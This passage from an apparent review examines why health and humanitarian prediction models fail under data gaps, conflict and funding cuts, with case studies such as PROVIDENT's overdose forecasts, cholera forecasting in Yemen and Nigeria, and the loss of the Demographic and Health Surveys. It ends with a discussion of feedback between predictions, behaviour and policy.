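Performance would decline somewhat even if nothing changed, because hospitals are more likely to adopt a model that happened to do well in validation. But this can't explain why all four systems kept getting worse after the sixth month.

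### Missing and late data

Kopanitsa then compared each system's calibration slope over time with indicators of several possible causes of the decline. In the table below, a more negative number means the slope was lower when the indicator was higher. The indicators are on a common scale.

| Indicator | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing inputs | −0.42 | −0.38 | −0.24 | −0.21 |
| Late data | −0.35 | −0.27 | −0.08 | −0.23 |
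| Change in which inputs were available | −0.22 | −0.34 | −0.19 | −0.37 |
| Change in how common the outcome was | −0.18 | −0.16 | −0.07 | −0.08 |
| Change in patient demographics | −0.05 | −0.04 | −0.03 | −0.06 |

Missing and late data tracked the decline much more closely than demographic change did. In Systems A and B, the inputs increasingly missing were recent vital signs, pending laboratory results, and forms that staff had not finished.

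Missing data can mislead a model even if the model has learned to handle it. Suppose staff mostly skip blood tests for patients who seem well, so patients without a recent result have a 3% risk, and the model learns this. Then the laboratory slows down, and half the patients without a result are now ordinary patients waiting for one, with a 9% risk. The true risk in the group is now 6%, but the model still predicts 3%.

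Late data can make predictions too extreme in another way. A model that treats a six-hour-old blood pressure reading as current will be as confident as if the reading were new, even though the old reading is less informative.

These explanations are plausible, but the study can't confirm them. It covers four systems at one organisation, with only 18 to 24 monthly data points for each. Several indicators that all worsen with time are hard to separate over such a short series. Kopanitsa's regression adjusted for time, and the main result held when any one system was left out. In 12 alternative versions of the analysis, missing inputs and late data were always associated with a lower slope. None of these checks can rule out a common cause, such as overcrowded wards, that both delayed the data and changed patients' care.

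Another weakness of the comparison with demographics is that the patients hardly seem to have changed. For System A, the share of predictions followed by the outcome ranged only from 8.7% to 9.1%. By the prior-odds formula, a change of that size would move the intercept by about 0.05, far less than the 0.38 it moved. The study therefore supports checking data quality in a hospital with a stable population, but it provides almost no evidence about a district that takes in thousands of displaced people, where demographic change could easily matter more than late laboratory results.

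Clinicians' responses to the systems could also have contributed. If an alert leads to earlier treatment and the patient recovers, the prediction looks like an overestimate. Kopanitsa acknowledges this problem but does not model it. System A's outcome rate stayed nearly constant, which makes a large effect less likely there.

The finding is still useful because a hospital can see a missing input immediately, whereas outcomes took one to three days to arrive for System A and two to eight weeks for System C. Researchers have therefore tried using missing and late data as early warnings.

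### PROVIDENT's data, model and target

The PROVIDENT model ranks neighbourhoods in Rhode Island by their risk of overdose deaths over the next six months. Researchers at Brown University, New York University and the University of California, Berkeley, developed it with the state health department. Health departments usually decide where to send help based on where people overdosed in the past. This approach can fail when the drug supply changes quickly, as it did when fentanyl, a very strong synthetic opioid, spread through the United States.

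The model covers 809 census block groups, small areas with about 600 to 3,000 residents each. Its developers used data from 2016 to mid-2020 from five sources:

- overdose deaths
- ambulance calls for non-fatal opioid overdoses
- prescriptions for opioid painkillers and for buprenorphine, a treatment for opioid addiction
- census survey data on residents and housing
- the locations of businesses, health care and social services

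The final prediction is a weighted average of two machine learning models. A gradient boosting machine, a tree-based method like CatBoost, has 92% of the weight and uses data from the previous two half-years. The other 8% goes to a "super learner", which combines several algorithms and uses only the latest half-year.

The health department judged that outreach organisations could give priority to about 20% of neighbourhoods. The developers and the department therefore agreed in advance that the top 20% had to contain at least 40% of the state's overdose deaths in the following six months. The list also had to include at least one neighbourhood in each of the state's 39 cities and towns. The developers compared the model with a list of the neighbourhoods that had the most past deaths, chosen under the same rule:

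| Half-year | Share of deaths in PROVIDENT's top 20% | Share in the 20% with the most past deaths |
|---|---|---|
| July–December 2019 (test) | 37.0% | 34.9% |
| January–June 2020 (test) | 43.3% | 32.1% |
| July–December 2020 (validation) | 42.4% | 36.4% |
| January–June 2021 (validation) | 45.7% | 36.0% |

PROVIDENT averaged 40.2% in the test periods, just above the target, and 44.1% in the validation periods. The improvement could easily be chance, because the margin of error for a single half-year is about 7 percentage points either way with so few deaths. Halifax, Allen and colleagues report in *Evaluating the predictive performance of different data sources to forecast overdose deaths* that Rhode Island had about 179 overdose deaths per half-year between 2019 and 2021. PROVIDENT's advantage over the list of past deaths is more convincing because it appears in all four periods, although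 it was only 2 points in the first.

The validation was a demanding test of the model's performance over time, because the pandemic had disrupted both the drug supply and health services. But PROVIDENT's target depends only on how the model ranks neighbourhoods, so the model would still meet it if a more dangerous drug doubled the risk in all of them.

A change in where people die is a greater threat to the model's accuracy. In the validation periods, the model flagged 52.5% of urban neighbourhoods with mostly non-White residents and 5.0% of those with mostly White residents. If a contaminated supply spread through mostly White urban neighbourhoods, the model would probably miss many of the first deaths there.

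A simpler model might have done nearly as well. Halifax and colleagues found that linear models using census data and one other source performed about as well as models using all six sources they tested. The other source could be ambulance, prescription or prison release data. The researchers also chose methods that a health department without machine learning specialists could use. A model with two data sources has fewer inputs that can go missing or arrive late, though census estimates averaged over five years can't reveal a sudden change in the drug supply.

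### How stable the high-risk list was

The developers issued six rounds of predictions between November 2021 and August 2024, using the latest data each time. In *Trajectories of neighborhood-level overdose risk predictions for prioritization of harm reduction services*, Skinner, Goedel and colleagues (2025) tracked which neighbourhoods the model labelled high-risk in each round and found 60 different patterns. The model flagged 7.9% of neighbourhoods every time, 18.7% in several rounds, and 73.4% rarely or never.

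Each list had about 162 neighbourhoods, of which about 64 (roughly 40%) were on all six. An organisation that kept using the first list would have continued to reach these persistently high-risk neighbourhoods but missed some that were added later.

Skinner and colleagues take this variability as a reason to keep updating the predictions. Updating is sensible, but a change in the list does not prove that the underlying risk changed. The median neighbourhood had one overdose death in the four and a half years of data used to build the model, so a single death or a few ambulance calls could move a neighbourhood near the cut-off on or off the list. Researchers could measure how much updating helped by comparing the number of later deaths in neighbourhoods on the original list with the number in those on the updated lists.

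The scores in the table above all come from before the trial. Scores from later rounds would be harder to interpret, because help sent to flagged neighbourhoods may prevent the deaths the model predicted.

### The randomised trial

The researchers randomly assigned the 39 cities and towns to two groups. In the intervention group (499 neighbourhoods), an online map showed outreach organisations which areas the model had flagged. In the control group (310 neighbourhoods), the map hid the model's predictions.

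*Sometimes I’m interested in seeing a fuller story to tell with numbers* reports that the researchers contracted with the organisations to use the forecasts when deciding where to send outreach workers and hand out naloxone, a drug that reverses opioid overdoses. Both groups were eligible for the same services. mayo.trials.co's *Preventing Overdose Using Information and Data From the Environment (PROVIDENT)* (2021), a copy of the trial's registry record from February 2023, lists these services as naloxone, safer prescribing, treatment with buprenorphine or methadone, and support from people in recovery. The trial therefore tested whether better information about where to send help would reduce overdoses.

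In *Assessing User Engagement With an Interactive Mapping Dashboard for Overdose Prevention*, Skinner, Neill and colleagues examined whether staff looked at the flagged areas. Thirty-six users from three organisations took part. The table gives the share of flagged neighbourhoods that anyone clicked on. Skinner's team left out the sixth round because it lasted only five weeks.

| Round | Began | Map showed the flag | Map hid the flag |
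|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 November 2021 | 91.6% | 52.2% |
| 2 | 14 June 2022 | 28.7% | 10.3% |
| 3 | 11 November 2022 | 61.1% | 43.3% |
| 4 | 26 July 2023 | 54.2% | 22.7% |
| 5 | 20 December 2023 | 31.5% | 32.9% |

In the first four rounds, users were more likely to click on a high-risk neighbourhood if the map showed its flag. By the fifth round the difference had disappeared, and users viewed fewer than a third of the flagged neighbourhoods. Skinner and colleagues suggest that the initial training sessions raised interest, which then faded. They conclude that organisations may be willing to use such predictions. The early rounds support that conclusion, but the fifth suggests that staff may not keep using a map for years. Clicking on a neighbourhood is also a very weak measure of use, because it doesn't show that anyone went there.

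The trial ended on 15 August 2024. Syfrah (2021), a copy of the registry record last updated in April 2026, lists the results as posted on 9 April 2026 but gives no figures. Brandon Marshall, who led the trial, discussed the findings in a webinar two weeks later. The webinar announcement from NDARC, an Australian research centre, *Neighbourhood-level forecasting to predict and prevent overdose deaths* (2026), gives no figures either. Searches up to early December 2026 found no journal article or other published account of the effect on overdoses. Until those figures are available, PROVIDENT can't support a claim that forecasts prevent overdoses or that they fail to.

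The main outcome is the number of fatal and non-fatal overdoses per 10,000 residents. The researchers changed their measure of non-fatal overdoses from emergency department visits in the February 2023 record to ambulance calls in the final record. Ambulance records leave out people whose friends drive them to hospital, while hospital records leave out people who refuse to go. Because the change applies to both groups, it need not bias the comparison, provided the researchers made it before seeing the results.

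### Why good predictions may not reduce deaths

A forecast can prevent deaths only if it leads to help in places that would not otherwise have received it, and only if that help works. The places on PROVIDENT's list accounted for 44.1% of deaths in the validation periods, compared with 36.2% for the list based on past deaths. The difference is about 14 deaths per half-year across the state.

Even if PROVIDENT worked as intended, its effect on deaths might be too small for the trial to detect. For a rough estimate, suppose the intervention towns had 62% of the state's deaths, the same as their share of neighbourhoods, and that organisations would otherwise have used the list of past deaths. At the 2019–2021 death rate, PROVIDENT's list would have covered about 48 more deaths in those towns over the 33 months of the trial. If extra help prevented one in ten of them, it would save about 5 lives.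 The same towns would have had about 600 overdose deaths in that time, and chance alone could move that total by nearly 50 in either direction.

Including non-fatal overdoses gives the trial many more events to count, but the combined total doesn't show when naloxone prevents a death. If someone revives a person with naloxone and then calls an ambulance, an overdose that would have been fatal is counted as non-fatal, and the total stays the same. Researchers would need to compare deaths separately to see this benefit, and there are few of them.

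The two groups may also have differed less than planned. The three organisations between them worked in all 39 cities and towns, so what staff learned in an intervention town could have affected their work in a control town. Someone who received naloxone in one town may also have used it in another.

The amount of help matters as well as where it goes. *Comparing Projected Fatal Overdose Outcomes and Costs of Strategies* (Zang, Bessey and colleagues, 2022) used a simulation of Rhode Island to estimate that 10,000 additional naloxone kits a year would prevent 25.3% of opioid overdose deaths if programmes gave them to people who inject drugs and distributed them according to local need. That estimate depends on the simulation's assumptions and is for additional kits. If a model is used only to redirect existing supplies, other places lose them, and any resulting deaths there reduce the benefit.

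More services don't guarantee fewer deaths either. The HEALing Communities Study, a large American trial, randomly assigned communities to receive a programme that expanded naloxone distribution, addiction treatment and safer prescribing. The first group received it from January 2020 to June 2022. NIDA's *NIH-funded intervention did not impact opioid-related overdose death rates over evaluation period* reports no detectable effect on death rates over the last 12 months of that period. The programme coincided with the pandemic, which made services harder to deliver.

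Overdose deaths can also fall for reasons unrelated to the model. They have dropped sharply across the United States since 2023, while PROVIDENT's trial was still running. Brown University's *Fewer overdoses, not increased naloxone use, may help explain decline* (2026) describes a study in which naloxone use did not rise relative to the number of overdoses, although many people credit naloxone for the decline. Researchers who only compared Rhode Island's deaths before and after the model was introduced could have mistaken this national decline for an effect of the model. The randomised control group protects against this mistake, but fewer deaths also make an effect harder to detect.

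A trial with an additional group could show whether a disappointing result came from the prediction or from the response to it. *Machine Learning Prediction and Reducing Overdoses With Electronic Health Record Nudges (mPROVEN)* describes such a design for American primary care. The trial randomly assigns clinics to usual care, a passive flag on the records of patients at high risk of overdose, or the same flag with prompts for doctors to make an active choice or justify a prescription. If only the clinics with prompts prescribe more safely, the prediction was useful but doctors needed more than a flag to act on it.

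## Case studies of war, displacement and funding cuts

Rhode Island kept counting overdose deaths and ambulance calls during the PROVIDENT trial, so researchers could compare the predictions with what happened. But in a war, clinics may close and stop reporting just as people flee and diseases spread.

Much of the evidence from such settings comes from case studies, which can show how a prediction goes wrong, for example because officials changed the definition of cholera halfway through an epidemic. But case studies, like the benchmarks, leave out places that lost their records, so they can't show how often models fail in wars.

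### Outbreak prediction in Nigeria

In *Topological data analysis for predicting disease outbreaks in humanitarian settings*, Opue, Okorie and Itita (2026) built models that predict cholera and measles outbreaks in Nigeria over the next four weeks. They used weekly data from 2018 to 2023 on climate, violence, displaced people, health services and poverty in 97 of the country's 774 local government areas.

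Topological data analysis describes the shape of a set of data points. It links any two points closer together than some distance, counts the clusters and loops that result, and repeats this as the distance grows. Opue and colleagues turned these counts into 25 inputs and added them to 15 ordinary ones, such as rainfall and the number of violent events. For each year from 2019 to 2023, they trained XGBoost on the earlier years and tested it on that year.

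With the topological inputs, the AUROC was 0.78 for cholera and 0.81 for measles. Without them, XGBoost scored 0.74 and 0.77 in the main comparison. Elsewhere the paper gives 0.70 for cholera with the same ordinary inputs, which would double the apparent benefit of the topological ones. The measles score may also be too high. One of the two definitions of a measles outbreak applies only where vaccination coverage, which is also an input, is below 80%, so the model could partly learn the definition.

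At the chosen threshold, the cholera model detected 72% of outbreaks, and 26% of its alerts were correct. Opue and colleagues report 3.2 false alerts per area per year, but their counts (3,580 false alerts in 25,284 area-weeks) give about 7, unless they merged alerts from successive weeks.

The cholera model's predicted risks are harder to trust than its ranking. Its Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for an outbreak, 0 for none), was 0.18, where lower is better. Outbreaks followed 7% of the area-weeks, so predicting 7% every time would have scored much better, at 0.07 × 0.93 = 0.065. The paper also reports a calibration slope of 0.94 and an average calibration error of 3 percentage points, but predictions that well calibrated could not have scored as badly as 0.18.

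One possible explanation is that the Brier score was calculated from unadjusted predictions. In training, Opue and colleagues weighted outbreak weeks so that together they counted as much as all other weeks. As in the South African HIV models, this inflates the predicted risks, and a predicted risk of 50% would mean an actual risk of about 7%.

### Which areas had complete data

Opue and colleagues included only areas with data of every kind, and these differed from the rest:

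| Average per area | 97 areas included | 677 areas left out |
|---|---|---|
| Violent events per week | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| Displaced people | 12,450 | 4,200 |
| Vaccination coverage | 62% | 68% |

Here, the areas with complete records were more violent, perhaps because aid agencies count people most carefully where many have fled. Otherwise, one might expect violence to leave an area with fewer records.

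The areas left out still had about 70% of the displaced people and 78% of the violent events, because they outnumber the included areas seven to one. These shares come from multiplying the averages by the number of areas.

The model would probably do worse there. Its AUROC for cholera was 0.81 in areas with more than 10 violent events a week and 0.75 in other areas. It was also lower in areas with vaccination coverage above 80% (0.72) and in areas with no recent outbreak (0.68). When Opue and colleagues trained a model in the north-east and tested it in the north-west, its AUROC was 0.73.

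Importance weighting could adjust for the lower level of violence in the excluded areas, since some of the 97 included areas were also fairly calm, but not for whatever made the excluded areas' records incomplete. Where clinics rarely report outbreaks, correct alerts can be counted as false alarms, as can happen when opioid use disorder goes undiagnosed. A health ministry would also have to fill in the missing inputs before running the model in the excluded areas.

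Even the 97 areas were missing about 16% of their expected weekly records. If clinics stopped reporting during the worst fighting, the test left out the weeks when a warning would have been most useful.

### Forecasting conflict to forecast refugee arrivals

If aid agencies knew where people would flee, they could send food and vaccines ahead of them. Xue, Schincariol and colleagues (2025), in *Using machine learning to forecast conflict events*, tried to predict this. They forecast where fighting would occur, then entered the forecast into Flee, a simulation in which individual people leave conflict zones and travel from place to place towards camps.

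Flee normally uses records of fighting, which don't exist for the future. Xue and colleagues replaced them with forecasts from a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. They tested Flee with these forecasts on four past wars in Africa, training the forest on data from the five years before each one.

The simulation's error is the sum of the gaps between the simulated and actual number of people in each camp, divided by the actual total. For example, if two camps hold 60,000 and 40,000 people and the simulation puts 50,000 in each, the error is 20,000/100,000 = 0.20, although only 10% of the people are in the wrong camp.

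Xue and colleagues tried two types of conflict forecast, one of fighting on each day and one of the date when fighting would first reach each place. With the more realistic of their two sets of rules for how people move, the average errors were:

| War | Recorded conflict | Forecast of daily fighting | Forecast of first fighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mali, 2012 | 0.36 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Burundi, 2015 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.31 |
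| South Sudan, 2013 | 0.43 | 0.34 | 0.38 |
| Central African Republic, 2013 | 0.27 | 0.42 | 0.34 |

Across both sets of rules, using forecast conflict gave a smaller error than using recorded conflict in 12 of 16 comparisons. All four exceptions came from the Central African Republic.

The quality of the conflict forecasts doesn't explain the changes in refugee error. In South Sudan, the daily forecast was about as good as guessing by AUROC and detected only about 5% of the days with fighting, yet the refugee error fell from 0.43 to 0.34. In the Central African Republic, the forecast was better than guessing (AUROC 0.65), but the refugee error rose from 0.27 to 0.42.

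Xue and colleagues found no clear link between the errors in the two steps, though four wars are too few to rule one out. They suggest that the conflict database may have missed major events or that the UN's refugee counts may be incomplete. Flee also uses the conflict data crudely, treating a place as a conflict zone from the time fighting starts there until the simulation ends.

The errors in the two steps may also have cancelled out. When Flee used recorded conflict in Mali, it produced too few arrivals for most of the period, while the random forest predicted too much conflict. If a simulation sends 30% too few people to a camp and an exaggerated conflict forecast raises that number by 40%, the result is 0.7 × 1.4 = 0.98 of the true number. Correcting only the conflict forecast would then leave the refugee prediction 30% too low. A good final score therefore doesn't validate either step,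 and an agency should check each one separately.

Flee also can't yet estimate accurately how many people a future conflict will displace. This limits its use for planning, because an agency needs to know how many vaccine doses to buy as well as where to send them.

### Cholera in Yemen

Yemen's cholera epidemic began in October 2016, during a civil war, and grew to more than a million suspected cases. In *Combating cholera by building predictive capabilities for pathogenic Vibrio cholerae in Yemen* (2023), Usmani, Brumfield and colleagues evaluated forecasts from 2017 to 2019. Their model uses fixed rules instead of machine learning. It predicts a high risk of cholera over the next four weeks where unusual heat followed by heavy rain coincides with poor water and sanitation.

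They checked whether the predicted risk and the number of cases in the following four weeks rose and fell together in each governorate (province). The number of governorates with a statistically significant correlation was:

| Year | Governorates with a significant correlation |
|---|---|
| 2017 | 19 of 21 |
| 2018 | 11 of 21 |
| 2019 | 15 of 20 |

The total is 45 of 62, or 73%, which is probably the source of the "72% accuracy" in the abstract. This measure is lenient because, with 52 weekly values, a correlation of about 0.28 counts as significant, and the overlap between four-week case totals makes significance easier to reach by chance. A more direct test was whether the model correctly predicted a rise or fall in cases. In the nine governorates with more than 100,000 cases, it was right 60% of the time on average, not far above the 50% expected from a coin toss.

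The drop in 2018 has at least two possible causes. The definition of cholera changed in Yemen that year, which is a measurement shift. In the team's earlier research in Bangladesh, cholera typically caused only 20–30% of acute diarrhoea, so changing which patients count as suspected cases could greatly alter the case count. Better water and sanitation could also have prevented cases that the weather would otherwise have caused.

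Usmani and colleagues think that aid most likely explains the poor match in the most populous governorates. They could be right, but they lacked water and sanitation data detailed enough to test this. Without such data, people could mistake a forecast's failure for evidence that an intervention worked.

*Forecasting the 2017-2018 Yemen Cholera Outbreak with Machine Learning* (Badkundri, Valbuena and colleagues, 2019) used XGBoost to predict new cholera cases up to eight weeks ahead. The researchers developed the model on data from July to early November 2017 and tested it on the following two to three months. Its typical error was 4.3 to 4.7 cases per 10,000 people over two weeks, while the average number of cases was 19.1.

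That average may make the error look smaller than it was. During development, the error fell from 6.9 for the nearest two weeks to 3.9 for the furthest, although distant forecasts are usually harder. Badkundri and colleagues suggest the error fell because the longer-range forecasts covered later weeks, when the epidemic looked different. If those weeks had fewer cases, the low error in the final test was partly due to its timing.

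Badkundri and colleagues also state that XGBoost beat linear regression in every test, but this is true only if two column headings in their results were swapped by mistake. If they were, XGBoost's lead in the final test was small for the nearest two weeks (4.3 against 4.6) and large at four to six weeks (4.7 against 10.5).

In two governorates with sudden outbreaks, the longer-range forecasts rose late and underestimated the peak. The COVID-19 case forecasts had the same weakness, although the teams that made them had far better data.

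### Malnutrition in Somalia

Surveys of child malnutrition are slow and expensive, and fighting can make them impossible. *Can we predict the burden of acute malnutrition in crisis-affected countries?* (Checchi, Frison and colleagues, 2022) tested whether models could estimate malnutrition where surveys were missing in Somalia and South Sudan, using data that aid agencies already collect, such as rainfall, food prices, armed conflict and measles cases. In Somalia, usable surveys were available from only 22 of 75 districts.

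They trained the models on about the first 70% of the data and tested them on the most recent 30%. Neither ordinary regression nor random forests performed well, and the paper concludes that the models are "not usable for action".

*Identification of factors associated with acute malnutrition in children under 5 years* (Reusken, Coffey and colleagues, 2025) reports more encouraging results from Somalia. Its random forest correctly predicted whether malnutrition would rise or fall over the next six months in many districts. But the model used the previous survey's malnutrition rate as an input, whereas Checchi and colleagues built their models to work in districts without earlier surveys, a harder and arguably more useful task.

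Missing data also limited the more successful model. Reusken and colleagues left 9 of 74 districts out of their forecasts because each lacked at least one survey result. They also dropped inputs with incomplete or unreliable data, including measles cases and water prices, which had both been important predictors in the earlier Somali model.

*Predicting acute food crises and discovering actionable drivers with causal machine learning* (2026) forecasts food crises in 80 countries three to nine months ahead. Recent conflict events were among its weakest predictors, but a separate causal analysis identified them as a main cause of crises. These results are compatible because fighting that breaks out after the forecast is made can cause a crisis without appearing in the model's inputs. It would be a mistake for a ministry to stop monitoring conflict because it was a weak predictor in a model.

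### The loss of the Demographic and Health Surveys

Funding cuts can damage data even where there is no war. Since 1984, the Demographic and Health Surveys (DHS) programme has run more than 400 national surveys in over 90 countries. For each survey, interviewers typically visit 5,000 to 30,000 households and ask about births, deaths, vaccination, illness and living conditions. Many of these countries don't register every birth and death, so the surveys are the only national source for some indicators.

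The United States Agency for International Development (USAID) paid for most of the Demographic and Health Surveys programme, and the American company ICF ran it. In early 2025, the Trump administration ended ICF's $236.8 million contract, which was due to run until 2029. *Demographic and Health Surveys reemerge with Gates funds after Trump cut* (Jerving, 2026) reports that this halted over two dozen surveys. Our World in Data's *The Demographic and Health Surveys brought crucial data* reports that in ten countries, interviewers had collected the data but nobody had finished analysing it.

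Other donors prevented a complete collapse. Zambia, Ethiopia and four other countries had additional funding and continued to receive technical help, according to PRB's *2025 DHS Meeting Report* (2025). ICF also gave several countries, including Nigeria and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, their nearly finished data. In July 2025, the Gates Foundation committed $39 million over three years, or about $13 million a year. The programme had cost the United States roughly $47 million a year.

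By May 2026, 15 surveys were under way and the programme had released six new datasets in six months, according to PRB's *Charting a Path Forward for the Demographic and Health Surveys Program* (2026). But the Gates grant ends in 2028, and some countries have postponed their surveys. ICF has also paused the revision of its core questionnaire, so new surveys may miss emerging health problems.

### How missing surveys affect models

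Some models use the surveys directly. The Nigerian outbreak model takes some of its socioeconomic inputs from them, and UN Women uses indicators based on them in some of its forecasts of poverty and gender inequality. Researchers can also use survey results as labels (the known outcomes a model learns from) or as an independent check on a model's predictions.

Cancelling a survey leaves a model with older labels. Countries usually hold a survey about every five years, so the latest results are at most about five years old. If a country misses one, its latest results can be ten years old by the time of the next survey. If vaccination coverage fell by 2 percentage points a year and nothing in the model's inputs revealed the decline, the model's estimates would be up to 10 points too high on the normal schedule and up to 20 points too high after a missed survey.

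Some countries may drop out of the training data altogether. For the least developed countries, the surveys supplied 57% of the data on under-five deaths used in the UN's 2024 population estimates. If surveys continue only in countries that can find new funding, a model will learn mainly from those countries and may perform badly in the poorest ones. Reweighting the data helps only if some of the remaining countries have conditions similar to those in the missing ones.

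The loss of an independent check is the hardest problem to work around. Suppose clinics in a district vaccinate 80,000 children and officials believe 100,000 live there, so reported coverage is 80%. If 40,000 displaced children have arrived uncounted, true coverage is 80,000/140,000, or 57%. A model trained on the clinic reports would predict about 80%, which would match the next report. A household survey that included the new arrivals could reveal the error.

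Other sources may not be able to replace the surveys, because the United States also cut support for censuses, clinic reporting systems and the registration of births and deaths (Abdel Ghany, Nur and colleagues, *In the wake of USAID cuts*, 2026).

### Documented and inferred harm

There is good evidence that the cuts have damaged data collection. *A Rapid Assessment of Impact and Resilience on National Statistical Systems* (2025), by the Task Force on Sustainable Demographic and Health Statistics through Surveys, reports that 45 of 68 national statistical offices had lost funding since January 2025. The true share could be lower, because only about half of the offices contacted replied, and those with problems had more reason to reply.

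It is still only an inference that the programme's closure has harmed predictions. The published accounts of the closure report lost surveys and funding, but they don't compare any model's accuracy before and after. The weak results measured in Yemen and Somalia date from before the cuts, so they don't show the cuts' effect.

The harm may also be small so far. If a survey is a year late, researchers might have to use six-year-old data instead of five-year-old data, which matters little for things that change slowly, such as household access to clean water. Models that forecast outbreaks week by week depend more on recent case reports than on surveys. The harm should grow if countries miss whole rounds of surveys after 2028.

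Researchers could measure the effect now by training a model on a country's older surveys, holding out the most recent one and checking how much the error grows as the training data get older. They could also use the newly released datasets to run a similar test on models already in use. But both tests require a recent survey, so they would exclude countries that no longer have one, where the errors may be largest.

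## Models of feedback between predictions, behaviour and policy

In Yemen, aid may have prevented some of the cholera cases that forecasts predicted for 2018. Even complete records could not have shown whether it did, because they would only cover what happened after people responded. People respond to an epidemic whether or not anyone has forecast it, for example by staying at home. They also respond to predictions, by sending help to the places or patients a model flags. Responses to an epidemic make its course harder to forecast, and responses to a prediction can also make the records misleading for anyone who later uses them to test or retrain the model.

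### How reactions to an epidemic change its course

Suppose each infected person infects 1.5 others, so cases are rising. News of full hospitals leads people to cut their contacts by 40%. Each infected person then infects only 0.9 others, and cases fall. When the hospitals empty, people start meeting again and cases rise. For a model whose only input is recent case counts, these changes in behaviour are a concept shift, and they are one reason forecasts fail at turning points.

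Hong, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Epidemic Forecasting and Behavioral Response Estimation with a Behavior-Coupled SEIR Model*, add this reaction to a standard simulation in which people move from susceptible to exposed, infectious and recovered. The rate of transmission is

β(t) = β₀(t) × (1 − x)

where β₀(t) is the rate without precautions, which varies with the season, and x is the share of people taking precautions. That share changes over time:

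rate of change of x = x(1 − x) × (payoff from precautions − payoff from none)

The payoffs depend on how many people are infected. When infections are rare, precautions seem not worth the trouble and x falls.

Hong and colleagues tested the model on hospital data from the first year of COVID-19 in four American states. They estimated infections from the hospital figures, fitted the payoffs to 120 days of data and then projected later infections. The table gives the typical error, measured in infected people per 10,000 residents.

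| State | 60 days, with behaviour | 60 days, without | 90 days, with behaviour | 90 days, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | 9.8 | 14.8 | 12.2 | 24.4 |
| Arizona | 5.1 | 11.6 | 15.6 | 26.7 |
| California | 3.9 | 7.5 | 11.2 | 16.3 |
| Colorado | 2.7 | 2.8 | 4.3 | 4.0 |

In Texas, Arizona and California, the model without behaviour predicted a rapid decline and missed the next wave. Including behaviour reduced the error by 31–56%. In Colorado, the assumed seasonal change in transmission alone produced another wave, so including behaviour did not improve the prediction.

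The comparison favours the model with behaviour because four payoff values in it were fitted to each state's data, while the other model took its transmission rates from the literature. Some of the improvement may therefore come from local fitting, and it would be fairer to compare against a model with a locally fitted transmission rate. The table also covers only one starting date per state.

Hong and colleagues cite a review of 276 studies that modelled COVID-19 interventions, of which 38% tried to include behaviour. In another review, which covered models with behavioural reactions, only 25% of studies compared forecasts with observed data. They also cite an analysis of death projections collected by the CDC, in which models that projected behavioural responses tended to be more accurate over long horizons. This is useful support for including behaviour because the projections were made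 in advance, but those models also differed in other ways that may explain their accuracy.

### Predicting the public's reaction and the government's

Mao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating adaptive human behavior into epidemic models with large language models*, use a language model to model how people react to an epidemic. They start with diaries in which French people listed their contacts before the pandemic. Each week, the language model receives the current rules and hospital admissions and predicts which contacts each person would keep. A simulation uses the remaining contacts to project admissions, which go into the language model's instructions for the following week.

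The researchers made forecasts from 13 weekly starting points in autumn 2020 and compared them with observed French hospital admissions. The forecasts had an average weighted interval score (lower is better) of 1,298, against 2,443 for the same simulation with contacts held at the latest level estimated from mobility data. The 95% intervals contained 96.2% of the observed values. The method matched a standard statistical model one week ahead and outperformed it at two to four weeks.

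The largest errors were in forecasts made shortly before France's second lockdown. The method accounted for the public's reactions but assumed the government's rules would stay the same, so it predicted too many contacts. When Mao and colleagues supplied the rules that France later adopted, which a forecaster in October 2020 would not have known, the average error was 2.8% one week ahead and 21.7% four weeks ahead.

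These were retrospective forecasts, and the language model's training data may have included information about the French epidemic, so Mao and colleagues hid the dates and the name of the disease. The results barely changed when they removed more clues or revealed the episode. This could mean that the model didn't use information about the epidemic from its training data, or that it identified the pandemic even with the clues removed. Only a forecast of a new epidemic can distinguish between these explanations.

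Information about policy can help other forecasting models too. *EpiWorld* (Memon, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested several on observed American data from the Omicron wave, with and without each week's policies as an input. Over 12 weeks, policy information reduced the error of a model called MechBayes from 0.93 to 0.59 on a logarithmic scale. The error of EARTH, a neural model that was already much more accurate, fell only from 0.27 to 0.22. The paper also reports that its own system for choosing policies cut hospital admissions by up to 59%, but only in a simulation. In another simulation, applying what the system had learned from Omicron to a first wave, in which nobody was yet immune, made results 12.1% worse.

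Researchers can also test models on an artificial policy change. In *SL-BiLEM*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained models on periods with only mild restrictions and tested them on a sudden strict lockdown. Their own model assumes that people grow more cautious as risk rises and change their behaviour gradually. Its error was 53% larger under lockdown than under familiar conditions, while the error of a neural network that learned only from past patterns grew by 1,142%. The network's percentage is inflated because it started with the lowest error, but it clearly generalised poorly to the lockdown.

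The results on observed outbreaks were closer. Wang and colleagues' model had the lowest error on a cruise ship and in a boarding school, each with only 14 days of data. In Illinois schools, a simple model in which people become cautious once cases pass a threshold had a slightly lower error than theirs (6.93 against 7.12).

Better data on behaviour would help, but people don't always report their behaviour accurately. *Toward World Models for Epidemiology* (Memon, Su et al., 2026) cites a study in Kenya in which 12% of people said they did not wear masks, while direct observation found that around 90% did not. A model that used the survey figure without correction would badly overestimate how cautious people were.

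### When aid follows a prediction

Suppose a model flags 100 districts as likely to have a cholera outbreak, and 60 of them would have one without help. Agencies send vaccines and clean water to all 100, which prevents half of the outbreaks. Only 30 outbreaks then occur, so the model's hit rate appears to have fallen from 60% to 30%, although it is no worse at finding districts in danger.

Once retrained on these records, the model will predict a 30% risk for such districts. If the agencies send aid only where the predicted risk is at least 50%, these districts will get none the following season, and 60 of them will have outbreaks.

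Retraining can also put districts in the wrong order. If another group of districts had a 40% risk and received no aid, the retrained model would rank them above the districts that originally had a 60% risk. Recalibration that keeps the ranking can't correct the error.

The outbreak records can't even show that retraining is a mistake, because a bad model combined with useless aid would produce the same records:

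| | Good model, effective aid | Poor model, useless aid |
|---|---|---|
| Outbreaks if nobody had sent aid | 60 | 30 |
| Outbreaks prevented | 30 | 0 |
| Outbreaks recorded | 30 | 30 |

In the first case the agencies should keep using the model, and in the second they should replace it. The scores from PROVIDENT's later rounds are ambiguous in the same way.

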